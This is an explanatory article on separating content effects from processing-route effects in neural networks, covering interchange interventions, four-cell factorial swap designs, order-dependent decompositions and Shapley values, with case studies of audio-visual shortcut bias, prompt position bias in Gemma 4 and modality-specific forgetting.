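# Swapping Inputs to Separate the Effect of Content from the Effect of Processing Route in Neural Networks

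## Why content and route are hard to tell apart

A neural network's answer depends on the content of its input. It can also depend on the route the input takes, such as whether it arrives as a picture or a sound, appears at the top or bottom of a prompt, or passes through one group of internal connections or another. To measure the two effects separately, an experimenter can swap pieces of real inputs between routes and record how the answer changes.

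*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (Ma and Lin, 2026) includes a case that shows why it is useful to separate the effects of content and route. A model receives a picture of a cello and a recording of a trumpet. When asked about the sound, it describes a cello. The obvious conclusion is that the model answers questions about sound from the picture.

The model may rely on pictures in general, but the cello itself could also explain the answer. It might fill the frame while the trumpet is faint, or "cello" might have been such a common answer in the training data that any hint of one, in picture or sound, is enough. The two explanations predict different answers in a case that nobody has tested yet, with the trumpet in the picture and the cello on the recording. If the model relies on pictures in general, it should answer "trumpet". If the cello is what matters, it should answer "cello" again. The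 original observation fits both explanations, and so would any number of similar ones in which the cello is always in the picture.

Content is the information in an input that bears on the answer, regardless of its form or where it arrives. A route is the part of the computation through which content reaches the output. The example has two contents, cello and trumpet, and two routes, one through the model's image encoder and one through its audio encoder, which turn pictures and sounds into numbers. If *y* is a numerical measure of the answer, then *y* = *f*(*c*, *r*) when a single content *c* arrives by route *r*. When both routes are in use, *y* = *f*(*c*_image, *c*_audio), where each position in the function is a route and the value in that position is its content.

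Now suppose a developer puts a warning in the system message (content *a* on route *A*) and, in a separate run, a reassurance in the user's message (content *b* on route *B*). Suppose too, generously, that content and route simply add up, with *s* for the strength of a content and *w* for the weight of a route:

*f*(*a*, *A*) = *s*(*a*) + *w*(*A*)

*f*(*b*, *B*) = *s*(*b*) + *w*(*B*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives [*s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*)] + [*w*(*A*) − *w*(*B*)]. A difference of 3 could come entirely from content (3 + 0), entirely from route (0 + 3), or from weaker content on a much heavier route (−2 + 5). Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because it only gives the sum of the two brackets again. Real networks need not be additive, which makes the two effects even harder to separate.

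A swap separates content from route by replacing the content on one route with content from another real input, while the other routes keep theirs. Ordinary data rarely contain such mismatches, since a video of a cello usually shows a cello and sounds like one. A model with its audio input disconnected could get many such videos right. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. The paper shifts soundtracks in time, mutes them and swaps them, and finds shortcuts of this kind across current open and closed models. A good score on natural videos is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the sound.

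### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and only a few of their parts matter for swapping experiments. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then revises it layer by layer. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. In models that also take pictures or sound, encoders produce further vectors, which commonly join the same sequence as the text.

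The residual stream is the running state that a transformer passes from layer to layer at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Information that enters early therefore stays available unless a later component cancels it by writing its negative.

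Layers contain two sorts of component. Multilayer perceptrons work on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions, many of them in parallel, and in a language model they only ever draw on the current position and earlier ones. What a head adds to the stream at position *i* is

output_*i* = Σ_*j* *A*_*ij* · *W* *x*_*j*

where *x*_*j* is the residual stream at position *j*, *W* is a matrix that training has fixed, and *A*_*ij* is the attention weight, the share that position *j* gets. *W* *x*_*j* is what the head moves, and *A*_*ij* determines where it comes from. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable operations, which is about as clean a split between content and route as a neural network offers. There is a catch, though. The model computes *A* from the *x*'s too, so a change of content at position *j* can also change how much of position *j*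 gets through.

After the last layer, unembedding converts the final activation into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalising step converts the logits into probabilities. The usual outcome measure in swapping experiments is the answer margin, which is the log-probability of one candidate answer minus that of another. In the cello case this is log *p*(cello) − log *p*(trumpet), which is positive when cello is the more probable answer. For answers of one token, the margin equals the difference between the two logits, because both log-probabilities subtract the same normalising term, which cancels. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) uses this equality to motivate logit differences as a measure.

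*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives two good reasons to measure the margin between the two answers instead of just recording which one comes out on top. A component that raises both answers equally, say by making any instrument name more likely, doesn't change the margin. The margin also shows partial effects. If a swap moves the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the top answer stays the same, but the margin falls from about 2.2 to about 0.4.

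### The interchange intervention

Exchanging a soundtrack requires nothing more than access to the inputs. To test a route deep inside the model, experimenters use an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching: they copy an internal activation from one run into another. The run that supplies the activation is the donor, and the run that receives it is the recipient. (Papers often say "source" for the donor and "base" or "target" for the recipient.) The procedure goes like this:

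1. Run the model on the donor input and save the activation at a chosen layer and position.
2. Run it on the recipient input and record the normal output.
3. Run the recipient input again, overwrite the activation at the chosen place with the saved one, and let the rest of the computation proceed from there.
4. Compare the outputs of the two recipient runs.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that one internal location holds the sum of the first two. The recipient input is (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, and the donor input is (4, 5, 6), which gives 15. If the hypothesis is right, copying the donor's value at that location into the recipient's run should make the network add 4 + 5 from the donor to 3 from the recipient and output 12. Neither input gives 12 on its own, so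 the prediction is fairly demanding. The hypothesis is proved only if the output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs.

The same paper gives an example of why finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. The network takes inputs *i*, *j* and *k* and has three internal units, which hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output copies the second unit and ignores the other two. A probe, which is a separate model trained to predict a quantity from an activation, will recover *i* + *j* perfectly from the first unit. But replacing that unit's value with any other value doesn't change the output, so the unit is not a route to the answer.

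The method looks much the same in language models. Lincroft and colleagues use a donor prompt about the Eiffel Tower and the recipient prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model normally completes with "Rome". They copy the layer-20 activation at the token "Tower" into the same layer of the recipient run, and the completion becomes "Paris". In that context, copying one activation was enough to produce the donor's answer. If the output had stayed "Rome", the natural interpretation would be that the relevant information is elsewhere, though a second copy of it at another position could also have left the output unchanged.

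A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab points out an advantage of using a value the network computed for another input as the replacement. Zeros or random perturbations may introduce values that no input would produce.

### Where routes are found

Some routes begin at the model's input. Modality is the clearest case, but a message's role (system or user) and its position in a long prompt are also routes of this kind. They are the easiest to experiment on, since anyone who can write the input can move content between them. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) studies audio language models using sentences that differ in one detail. In one example, Stoppard has been married three times in one version and twice in the other, and the model is asked how many times he has been married. When speech and text conflict, the paper measures text bias as the accuracy for text minus the accuracy for audio, and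 treats a gap above 0.1 as prominent.

Other routes are internal connections, which can be changed without changing the input. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) gave models mismatched pictures and sounds and then blocked particular connections. Blocking access to the audio reduced performance on audio understanding by up to about half, with the largest losses in the final layers. Blocking the visual connections in the deep layers restored audio understanding. This makes it unlikely that the models simply can't process the sound. Usable audio information was present, but visual information interfered with it late in the computation. Blocking removes content without replacing it, so it is not a swap, but it does show that a route can matter long after the input enters the network.

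A route can also be a sub-network selected within the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router uses each token's activation to send it to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. This is the most difficult kind of route to study. An experimenter can choose whether a fact arrives as speech or text, but the router's choice depends on the activation, and so on the content. Changing the content may therefore change the route as well.

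### Where the method comes from

The logic of swapping inputs is much older than neural networks. Suppose a taster always gets one drink in a red cup and another in a blue cup. An experimenter could then mistake a preference for red cups for a preference for the drink in them. Careful experimenters therefore also swap the cups, which is called counterbalancing. Crossover trials in medicine apply a similar idea to time by giving patients the same treatments in different orders. Factorial experiments go further and run every combination of the factors. Ma and Lin cite Ronald Fisher's 1935 book *The Design of Experiments* for this design.

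Vision research has a close precedent. When each eye receives a different image, perception alternates between the two, and the competition could be between the images (content) or between the eyes (route). A fixed display can't separate these possibilities, because each eye always sees the same image. Bhardwaj and O'Shea (2012), in *Temporal Analysis of Image-Rivalry Suppression*, swapped the images between the eyes every 333 milliseconds and measured how strongly perception suppressed the losing image, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppression was 0.43 with static images and 0.50 with flickering ones, but only 0.24 when the images flickered and swapped. This experiment had only three observers, although it replicated an earlier result. In a later experiment, suppression was weak right after each swap and grew stronger before the next. Bhardwaj and O'Shea propose that competition between images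 explains the weak early suppression and that competition between eyes adds to it afterwards.

Causal mediation analysis, which came from philosophy and statistics, measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) traces the method from David Lewis's 1973 account, which defined causation by what would have happened without the cause, to the definitions of direct and indirect effects by Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Judea Pearl in 2001.

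In the 1980s, researchers had little need for internal interventions because they could often work out what a small neural network was doing by inspecting its weights. Mueller and colleagues place the first hints of the current wave of interventions in 2017 and 2018, when researchers began forcing individual neurons on or off and adjusting activations directly. Two papers from 2020 set the pattern for later work. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues) applied mediation analysis to language models, and *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts) contributed the interchange intervention. The second paper tested whether the model BERT stores the relation between two words, such as "dance" and "move", and reverses it under negation. The interventions suggested that it does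 on large subsets of the examples.

Networks suit these experiments better than patients do. A doctor can't observe how the same patient would have responded to the other drug at the same moment, and in a crossover trial the first treatment may still affect the patient during the second. A network with fixed weights carries nothing over between independent runs, and the experimenter can set any activation to any value. Natural video may rarely pair the sight of a trumpet with the sound of a cello, but an experimenter can test that pairing with one more run.

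## Crossing content with route in a four-cell test

Pictures of a cello and a trumpet can be combined with the sounds of the two instruments in four ways, each called a cell. Two cells are ordinary videos in which picture and sound match, and the other two pair each picture with the other instrument's sound. An experimenter who runs all four cells gets four answer margins, which are enough to work out how much the picture matters, how much the sound matters, and how much the effect of one depends on the other.

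### Main effects and the interaction

The test starts with two real videos and a question to which they have different answers, such as "Is there a cello sound?" Ma and Lin call the video with the answer "yes" the own item and the other the partner. The answer margin is *m*_uv when the image comes from video *u* and the audio from video *v*, with o for own and x for partner. In every cell, the margin is log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no), so a positive value always favours the own video's answer.

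The main effect of the audio is the average fall in the margin when the partner's audio replaces the own audio, taken over both images:

*E*_A = ½[(*m*_oo − *m*_ox) + (*m*_xo − *m*_xx)]

The main effect of the image (V for vision) has the same form:

*E*_V = ½[(*m*_oo − *m*_xo) + (*m*_ox − *m*_xx)]

The interaction is half the difference between the audio's effect with the own image and its effect with the partner's image:

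ψ = ½[(*m*_oo − *m*_ox) − (*m*_xo − *m*_xx)]

Here is an invented example:

| | Own audio | Partner audio |
|---|---|---|
| Own image | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Partner image | 1.6 | −2.0 |

Changing the audio lowers the margin by 2.6 with the own image and by 3.6 with the partner's image, so the main effect of the audio is 3.1. Changing the image lowers the margin by 1.4 or 2.4, depending on the audio, so its main effect is 1.9. The interaction is ½(2.6 − 3.6) = −0.5, and the image's two effects give the same number. The image's share of the summed main effects is 1.9/(3.1 + 1.9) = 0.38, but it should be 0 for a question about sound.

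The statistician Frank Yates defined these quantities in 1935 for agricultural experiments. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) gives his two reasons for including the factor of one half in the interaction. It makes all three estimates equally precise, and it allows the separate effects to be recovered by adding the interaction to the main effect or subtracting it. In the example, the audio's effect is 3.1 − 0.5 = 2.6 with the own image and 3.1 + 0.5 = 3.6 with the partner's.

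Swapping the audio once and the image once can't show whether the two interact, which was Ronald Fisher's objection to single-factor experiments. He thought it even more important that a conclusion has a wider basis if it holds while other conditions vary. Crossing the factors is also efficient, because every observation counts towards both main effects. Walwyn and colleagues describe a trial that relied on this efficiency, in which 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks received streptokinase or a placebo, and aspirin or a placebo, in all four combinations. The investigators assumed that the two drugs didn't interact, so they could use every patient to estimate the effect of each drug. Where factors do interact, Yates advised that readers will usually also want the effect of each factor at each level of the other. These estimates have √2 times the standard error of a main effect.

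### What two mismatched cells can measure

A smaller test runs only the two mismatched cells. It is still a counterbalanced swap, since each video supplies the image once and the audio once. Half the difference between the cells is ½(1.6 − 0.4) = 0.6, which equals ½(*E*_A − *E*_V). A positive value means that the output tends to follow the audio when the audio and image conflict.

It can't provide the size of either effect. A model with an audio effect of 1.2 that ignores pictures completely would also score 0.6, so the score can't show whether the picture has any influence on questions about sound.

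The mean of the two mismatched cells is also easy to misread. Since each answer has the image's support once and the audio's support once, the mean looks like a measure of answer preference, the model's general lean towards "yes". In the example it is 1.0, but the mean of all four cells is 0.75. The reason is that each cell is the four-cell mean plus or minus half of each effect, and the interaction has the same sign in both mismatched cells:

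mean of the mismatched cells = four-cell mean − ψ/2 = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.0

The mean of the matched cells is 0.5, which is off by the same amount in the other direction. A two-cell swap therefore mixes answer preference with interaction, and adding more video pairs will not separate them. By the same calculation, ψ can also be read as the mean of the matched cells minus the mean of the mismatched cells.

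### The order of the swaps

Going from the own video to the partner video lowers the margin from 3.0 to −2.0, a total of 5.0. How much of this comes from the audio depends on which input the experimenter swaps first, and both orders give a correct calculation. Swapping the audio first lowers the margin by 2.6, or 52% of the total, and then swapping the image lowers it by the other 2.4. If the experimenter swaps the image first, it accounts for only 1.4, and the audio accounts for 3.6, or 72%.

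Economists have the same problem with the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a standard way of explaining a gap between two groups. Suppose men earn more than women on average. Part of the gap may come from characteristics, such as years of experience, and part from coefficients, which are the amounts that employers pay for each characteristic. With *x* for average characteristics and β for coefficients, the gap is *x*_M β_M − *x*_F β_F, and there are two ways to split it:

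(*x*_M − *x*_F) β_F + *x*_M (β_M − β_F)

(*x*_M − *x*_F) β_M + *x*_F (β_M − β_F)

The first line values the difference in characteristics at women's rates of pay, and the second values it at men's. The two values differ by (*x*_M − *x*_F)(β_M − β_F), which is the interaction. Each line counts the interaction as part of the effect of whichever factor changes second.

Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, proves that the results of a decomposition are the same in every order only if all the interactions are zero. In his study of German income inequality, changes in what the labour market paid for household characteristics accounted for 22% to 35% of the rise in inequality, depending on the order, and changes in the tax system accounted for 13% to 28%. Biewen therefore recommends reporting the interaction separately. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you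 may think* (2021) supports this with the example of instant coffee. The drink requires both powder and water, yet a step-by-step decomposition attributes all the pleasure to whichever is added last.

This is good advice, but it still leaves a choice of starting point. Starting from the own video, the separate swaps lower the margin by 2.6 and 1.4, while swapping both lowers it by 5.0, which is 1.0 more than their sum. Starting from the partner video, the separate swaps raise the margin by 3.6 and 2.4, while swapping both raises it by 5.0, which is 1.0 less than their sum. The two routes therefore look complementary from the first starting point and redundant from the second, even though the four numbers are the same. Natural direct effects (the change with a mediator held at its old value) and natural indirect effects (the change when only the mediator moves) depend on the starting point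 in a similar way.

The starting point can reverse the sign of an effect. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, compared deaths among men and women in intensive care. In one group of patients, the men's death rate was 0.035 higher. Differences in the patients' condition at admission contributed 0.021 to the gap with women as the reference and −0.007 with men as the reference, although the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Across 139 subsets of the data, at least one component changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a transformer trained to make predictions from tables. The reversals were significant at the 5% level in only 2 and 19 of these subsets, respectively, so noise probably explains many of them. But Quintero and colleagues prove that reversals can happen even with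 unlimited data, and they recommend reporting both directions.

### Averaging over orders with more than two routes

We can avoid choosing an order by averaging over all of them. With two routes, the audio gets ½(2.6 + 3.6) = 3.1 and the image gets ½(2.4 + 1.4) = 1.9. These are the main effects again, and they add up to the total of 5.0.

With more routes, the average over orders is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses it to explain why two runs of a forecast differ when several inputs have changed between them. Let *v*(*S*) be the outcome after switching the routes in a set *S*. With *k* routes, the value for route *i* is

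φ_i = Σ_*S* [|*S*|! (*k* − |*S*| − 1)! / *k*!] · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other routes. The second bracket is the change from switching route *i* after the routes in *S*. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly those routes come before it. The values always add up to the total change.

Crossed tests also require every combination of routes, so each new route doubles the number of combinations. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) applies the method to seven groups of transitions between patients' health states and needs 2⁷ = 128 combinations.

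With three or more routes, Shapley values and main effects can differ. Suppose the margin rises by 6 only if the image, the audio and the subtitles all come from the own video. Switching the image then has an effect in only one of the four settings of the other two routes, so its main effect is 6/4 = 1.5, and the three main effects add up to only 4.5. Each route's Shapley value is 2 because, as *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) explains, the method divides an interaction equally among the factors that take part in it. The same paper warns that a variable the function doesn't use can still get a positive value if it is correlated with one the function does use. Crossing the routes removes those correlations, which is a good reason to compute Shapley values from swapped inputs instead of ordinary data.

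An equal division is a convention, and the average can hide differences between comparisons. In the intensive-care example, averaging 0.021 and −0.007 gives 0.007, which describes neither comparison. Quintero and colleagues object to Shapley averaging for this reason. A value near zero also doesn't show that a model ignores a route. *Lluna* (2026) reports exact Shapley values for one model over all subsets of its inputs. On one task, the subtitles had an average contribution of −0.007 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) but positive interactions of about 0.029 with both the audio and the images. All these values are small, but someone who saw only the average would conclude that the subtitles did nothing.

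Several studies of multimodal models turn Shapley values into shares. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) computes the contributions of sound and lip movements to each token in speech recognition. For audio language models, *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) adds up the absolute Shapley values of all the audio tokens and divides by the total for audio and text, so a balanced model scores 0.5. Because the method takes absolute values before adding, two audio tokens that push the answer in opposite directions both increase the audio's share, even if their effects cancel out.

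### Log-odds and probabilities

An interaction is a departure from additivity, so it depends on whether the experimenter adds margins or probabilities. If "yes" and "no" are the only two answers, a margin *m* corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)) for "yes". This curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so moving the margin from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but moving it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.10.

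Suppose the four margins are 4, 2, 2 and 0. Each swap lowers the margin by 2 whatever the other input is, so the interaction is zero on the margin scale. The corresponding probabilities are 0.98, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.50, which have an interaction of −0.14. Conversely, probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 are additive, but the corresponding margins have an interaction of +0.25. In the worked example, the interaction is 16% of the audio effect on the margin scale and 34% on the probability scale, though the image's share is nearly the same on both (0.38 and 0.36).

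Neither scale is uniquely correct. Margins are closer to what the network computes, since its last step produces logits, while probabilities are closer to what a user sees. In a reversal, swapping the audio raises the margin with one image and lowers it with the other, and this interaction remains on any scale that keeps the cells in the same order. For any other interaction between two routes, researchers should state the scale on which it appears.

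### The Factorized Modality Diagnostic

Ma and Lin applied the four-cell design to models that accept text, images and sound, and called their version the Factorized Modality Diagnostic. They took their questions from MUSIC-AVQA, a dataset about musical videos. They grouped all the videos that share a question into a family, and kept the families that had at least two videos with the answer "yes" and two with "no". This left 387 families, of which 193 had questions about the sound, 80 about the image and 114 about both. They drew two pairs of videos from each family. They used 130 families for development and set the other 257 aside, unexamined, until they had finished training.

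Their summary measure is the Shortcut Index, |*E*_V|/(|*E*_A| + |*E*_V|), which is the image's share from the worked example. It should be 0 for questions about sound and 1 for questions about images. The table gives the results for the 65 development families with questions about sound. HumanOmniV2 and the early fine-tune are both further-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, while MiniCPM-o-2.6 belongs to a different model family. The native prompt includes the instructions and answer format from training, and the neutral prompt leaves them out.

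| Model and prompt | Audio effect | Image effect | Interaction | Shortcut Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, native | 1.64 | 1.68 | −0.48 | 0.478 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, neutral | 1.89 | 1.27 | −0.56 | 0.419 |
| HumanOmniV2, native | 1.59 | 1.40 | −0.51 | 0.498 |
| HumanOmniV2, neutral | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.35 | 0.486 |
| Early fine-tune, native | 0.89 | 0.89 | −0.36 | 0.484 |
| Early fine-tune, neutral | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.05 | 0.565 |
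| MiniCPM-o-2.6, neutral | 1.57 | 1.88 | −0.45 | 0.554 |

In every row, the image changed the answer to a question about sound roughly as much as the sound did. (The index is an average over families, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the average effects.)

Two effects that were pure noise would also produce an index near one half, but Ma and Lin have good evidence that their effects aren't noise. When they shuffled the links between families and videos 1,000 times, both effects centred on zero, and the real effects lay well outside the shuffled range. The index also isn't near one half for every question. For questions about images, the three models they report had an image effect more than twice the audio effect, with indices from 0.72 to 0.80.

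All the interactions are negative, and only the one for the early fine-tune with the neutral prompt has a confidence interval that includes zero. Ma and Lin think the margin saturates, so a second input that supports "yes" adds less than it would alone. Other explanations would also fit the numbers, and a different scale might shrink or remove the interaction. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this, because the interaction is smaller than both main effects in every row. On average, swapping either input therefore moves the margin in the same direction whatever the other input is.

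The index compares the influence of these pictures with the influence of these recordings. It does not account for whether a picture of a cello is as clear as the sound of one, so a faint recording could raise the index even if the network has no general preference for images.

### Retraining on the swapped cells

Ma and Lin then used the same grid as training data, in a method they call DMC-Repair. They started with a version of Qwen2.5-Omni that they had fine-tuned on separate descriptions of sound and image. They made 6,176 training cells from 2,036 pairs of videos outside the diagnostic families. In each cell, the audio determines the correct answer to a question about sound, and the image determines the correct answer to a question about the image. For questions about both, they kept only the two original videos, since the mismatched cells have no known answer.

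In a complete grid, each image appears once with each answer, and so does each kind of cell, matched or mismatched. A model that looks only at the image, or only at whether image and sound agree, will be right half the time on a question about sound. The training loss for a cell is

max(0, 1 − [*s*(correct answer) − *s*(other answer)])

where *s* is the average log-probability per token of an answer. A cell stops influencing the training once the correct answer leads by 1.

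On the 128 sealed families with questions about sound, the Shortcut Index fell from 0.559 to 0.224, a reduction of 59.9%. Ma and Lin also let the models write their answers freely and counted how often the answer followed the audio on mismatched cells. This rate rose from about 43% by 13.7 percentage points (95% interval 7.4 to 19.7). The index rose towards 1 for questions about images, so the model hadn't simply learned to ignore pictures.

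The two measures give rather different estimates of how much of the problem remains. In the development families, the average image effect fell from 1.05 to about 0.07, while the index stayed near 0.19. The gap arises partly because the index takes the absolute effect in each family, so small effects in opposite directions can't cancel. The free answers are less encouraging, since more than two fifths of those on mismatched cells still didn't follow the audio. In some of these cases, the model may have failed to recognise the sound. Even on ordinary matched videos, the retrained model preferred the right answer to a question about sound only 72% of the time, up from 64%.

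Ma and Lin ran several control experiments that help identify what produced the improvement. They used a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, and it reached an index of 0.208 with the complete grid.

- Training the model to report a mismatch, with the same swapped inputs, left the index 0.213 higher.
- Removing one input instead of swapping it left the index 0.195 higher.
- Using only one of the two mismatched cells from each pair left the index 0.069 higher.

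The last control shows that counterbalancing matters in training as well as in measurement. With three cells, one of the two images always appears with the same answer, so the model can still use the image to help predict the answer. In a separate comparison on a smaller training set, using only the original videos gave about a third of the reduction and no detectable improvement in the free answers.

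Rewarding the model for attending to the right input worked much less well. Ma and Lin tried four forms of reinforcement learning in which a judge scored the model's description of the image and audio. Three increased the image effect, and the fourth was inconclusive. In one case, the judge gave credit for the visual description about three times as often as for the audio description. They also considered rewarding answers that changed with the audio but not with the image, but no response in a trial of 179 prompts would have earned the reward. Once the model wrote out its reasoning, its answer depended far more on that text than on the image or audio.

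The effect of the retraining carried over to other data. On 104 families from AVQA, a dataset of everyday sounds, the image effect fell by 62% without any training on that dataset. Ma and Lin collected free answers for 40 of those families, and the share that followed the audio on mismatched cells rose from 44% to 63%. Retraining MiniCPM-o-2.6 on the same cells cut its index by about half. The diagnostic questions are yes-or-no, so the results may not extend to open-ended ones.

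### Position and source labels in Gemma 4

The same design works when both contents are text and the routes are positions in a prompt. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Gemma 4-e4b, an open model from Google, two short documents. An official guideline recommended one word, and a more recent team update recommended another. The outcome *e* is the answer margin, here "Waterfall" minus "Agile". The test varies which document comes first and which word goes in the update.

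| Cell | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall |
| *e*₂ | Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile |
| *e*₃ | Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile |
| *e*₄ | Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall |

Fitch calculates three effects:

word preference = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ + *e*₄)/4

source framing = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ − *e*₃ − *e*₄)/4

position = (*e*₁ − *e*₂ − *e*₃ + *e*₄)/4

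Framing is positive if the model favours the word in the update, and position is positive if it favours the word in the second document. The position formula is an interaction because the position of "Waterfall" depends on both the order of the documents and which one contains the word. With this choice of factors, the interaction is the effect of the route. The main effect of document order, (*e*₁ − *e*₂ + *e*₃ − *e*₄)/4, serves as a check and should be close to zero.

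In the condition that Fitch considers cleanest, framing was +1.054 nats and position was −0.265. The model favoured the more recent update over the official guideline and, less strongly, whatever came first. Word preference and the check were both close to zero. Because these formulas divide by 4, the numbers are half the size of main effects as Ma and Lin define them, so the full difference due to framing is about 2.1 nats. In a pilot without full counterbalancing, word preference alone had produced a spurious swing of 1.58 nats. The pilot shows how easily a preference for one word could be mistaken for an effect of position, but Fitch doesn't consider its data good enough to support any other conclusion.

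Across ten versions of the prompt, the preference for the first document never changed direction, but its size ranged from 0.172 to 0.884 nats. Fitch concludes that no single number can describe the model's position bias. The fivefold range may overstate the variation, because the figures for some versions average over two assignments of wording to documents, while others use only one. Among the four versions in which the documents were identical except for the answer, the largest effect was less than twice the smallest. Still, removing a repeated phrase such as "is Agile" from documents with neutral headings strengthened the preference by 0.4 nats. Fitch removed the phrase to test whether the model was copying it from the first document, in which case the preference should have weakened.

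The evidence comes from one small model and 13 pairs of project-management terms. Fitch could run a second check, measuring an effect that should have been absent, in eight conditions. The effect was not zero in five of them, although the largest discrepancy was about 15% of the framing effect. The cleanest condition is that clean partly because a word pair that had failed the check there was excluded. In that condition, both the heading and the sentence below it identified the source. Fitch never crossed headings with sentences there, so the framing effect of 1.054 nats can't be divided between them.

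## Keeping content the same and isolating one route

Running all four cells cancels a model's preference for cellos over trumpets, but a picture of a cello may still be more or less informative than the sound of one, and the two routes may still differ in ways the experimenter doesn't have in mind. A claim that a route matters in itself therefore requires both that the content was the same on both routes and that only the route changed.

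If the two contents are merely assumed to be equivalent, any difference between them can be mistaken for an effect of the route, as with the warning in the system message and the reassurance in the user's message. Several features of a route can also change together. If moving a message changes both its channel (system or user message) and its position, either change could explain the result.

### Learning about music by ear and by reading

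A model that accepts sound and text can find out that *Für Elise* is calm by listening to it or by reading a description. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked whether later training damages one of these routes more than the other. They set four conditions for a fair comparison:

- Both routes must lead to the same question and the same correct answer.
- The later training must put the same pressure on both routes.
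- The description must not give the answer away in a manner that makes reading trivially easier.
- The experimenters must record how much each route gained from the first round of training and adjust for any difference.

The experiment has three phases. Phase 0 tests the untouched model on both routes. In phase 1, the model trains on 6,750 audio examples and 6,750 text examples with correct answers, plus 1,500 general instructions. In phase 2, it trains on 12,000 examples of each kind, with each correct answer replaced by a wrong one from the same category, so a calm piece might be described as energetic. After each phase, the model answers 500 questions about recordings that it never trained on. The score is the similarity between vectors that represent the meaning of its answer and the correct one, where 1 means identical meaning.

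The table shows how far each score fell in phase 2, and how far text was ahead of audio when that phase began.

| Model | Fall, audio | Fall, text | Forgetting gap | Text's lead before phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.235 | 0.289 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| SALMONN | 0.232 | 0.276 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.175 | 0.281 | 0.106 | 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.242 | 0.271 | 0.029 | 0.028 |

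The loss was larger for text in every model, and every 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. Two more runs of Qwen2-Audio gave nearly the same gap. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models more easily forget what they learn by reading than what they learn by listening.

The last two columns suggest that text may have fallen further simply because it started higher, with phase 2 pushing both routes down to a common floor. In all four models, the gap is almost exactly text's lead at the start of phase 2, so both routes finish at the same level. Qwen2-Audio, for instance, ends at 0.484 on each. The statistical adjustment doesn't account for this, because it uses each route's gain during phase 1 and not its level afterwards. Audio gained more than text in every model but still started phase 2 behind.

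Some of the control experiments also fit this explanation. In one, Liu and colleagues replaced the wrong answers with correctly labelled training on a different task, recognising emotions in dialogue. Both falls were much larger, but the gap between them was 0.058 in one version of the test and 0.050 in another. Because text started 0.054 ahead, the two routes again finished within 0.005 of each other. In another experiment, they overwrote the answers on one route only. The gap shrank to 0.032 when they overwrote only the audio examples and grew to 0.071 when they overwrote only the text, so the overwritten route finished about 0.02 lower than the other each time. This suggests that the two routes are partly separate, but it isn't evidence that text is the more fragile one.

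A second measure, the average log-probability of the correct answer, supports the original claim better. The audio route's drop was 29% to 42% smaller than the text route's, and log-probabilities have no obvious floor where the two routes would meet. Even on this measure, the difference between the routes wasn't significant in either version of the emotion experiment.

The model trains on both routes together and is tested on new questions, with the recording or description in the prompt. Forgetting here therefore means getting worse at answering from that input, which is different from failing to retain a fact the model once heard or read. Liu and colleagues themselves say that phase 1 mostly doesn't add new knowledge.

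### Whether a description has the same content as a recording

Only information that bears on the answer counts as content. A recording of *Für Elise* contains far more information than a sentence about it, but very little of the extra detail matters for a question about mood. The sentence also states in words what a listener would have to work out from the recording. The descriptions came from the dataset's own answers to the request "Describe the audio", so for many questions the hard part, interpreting the audio, was already done.

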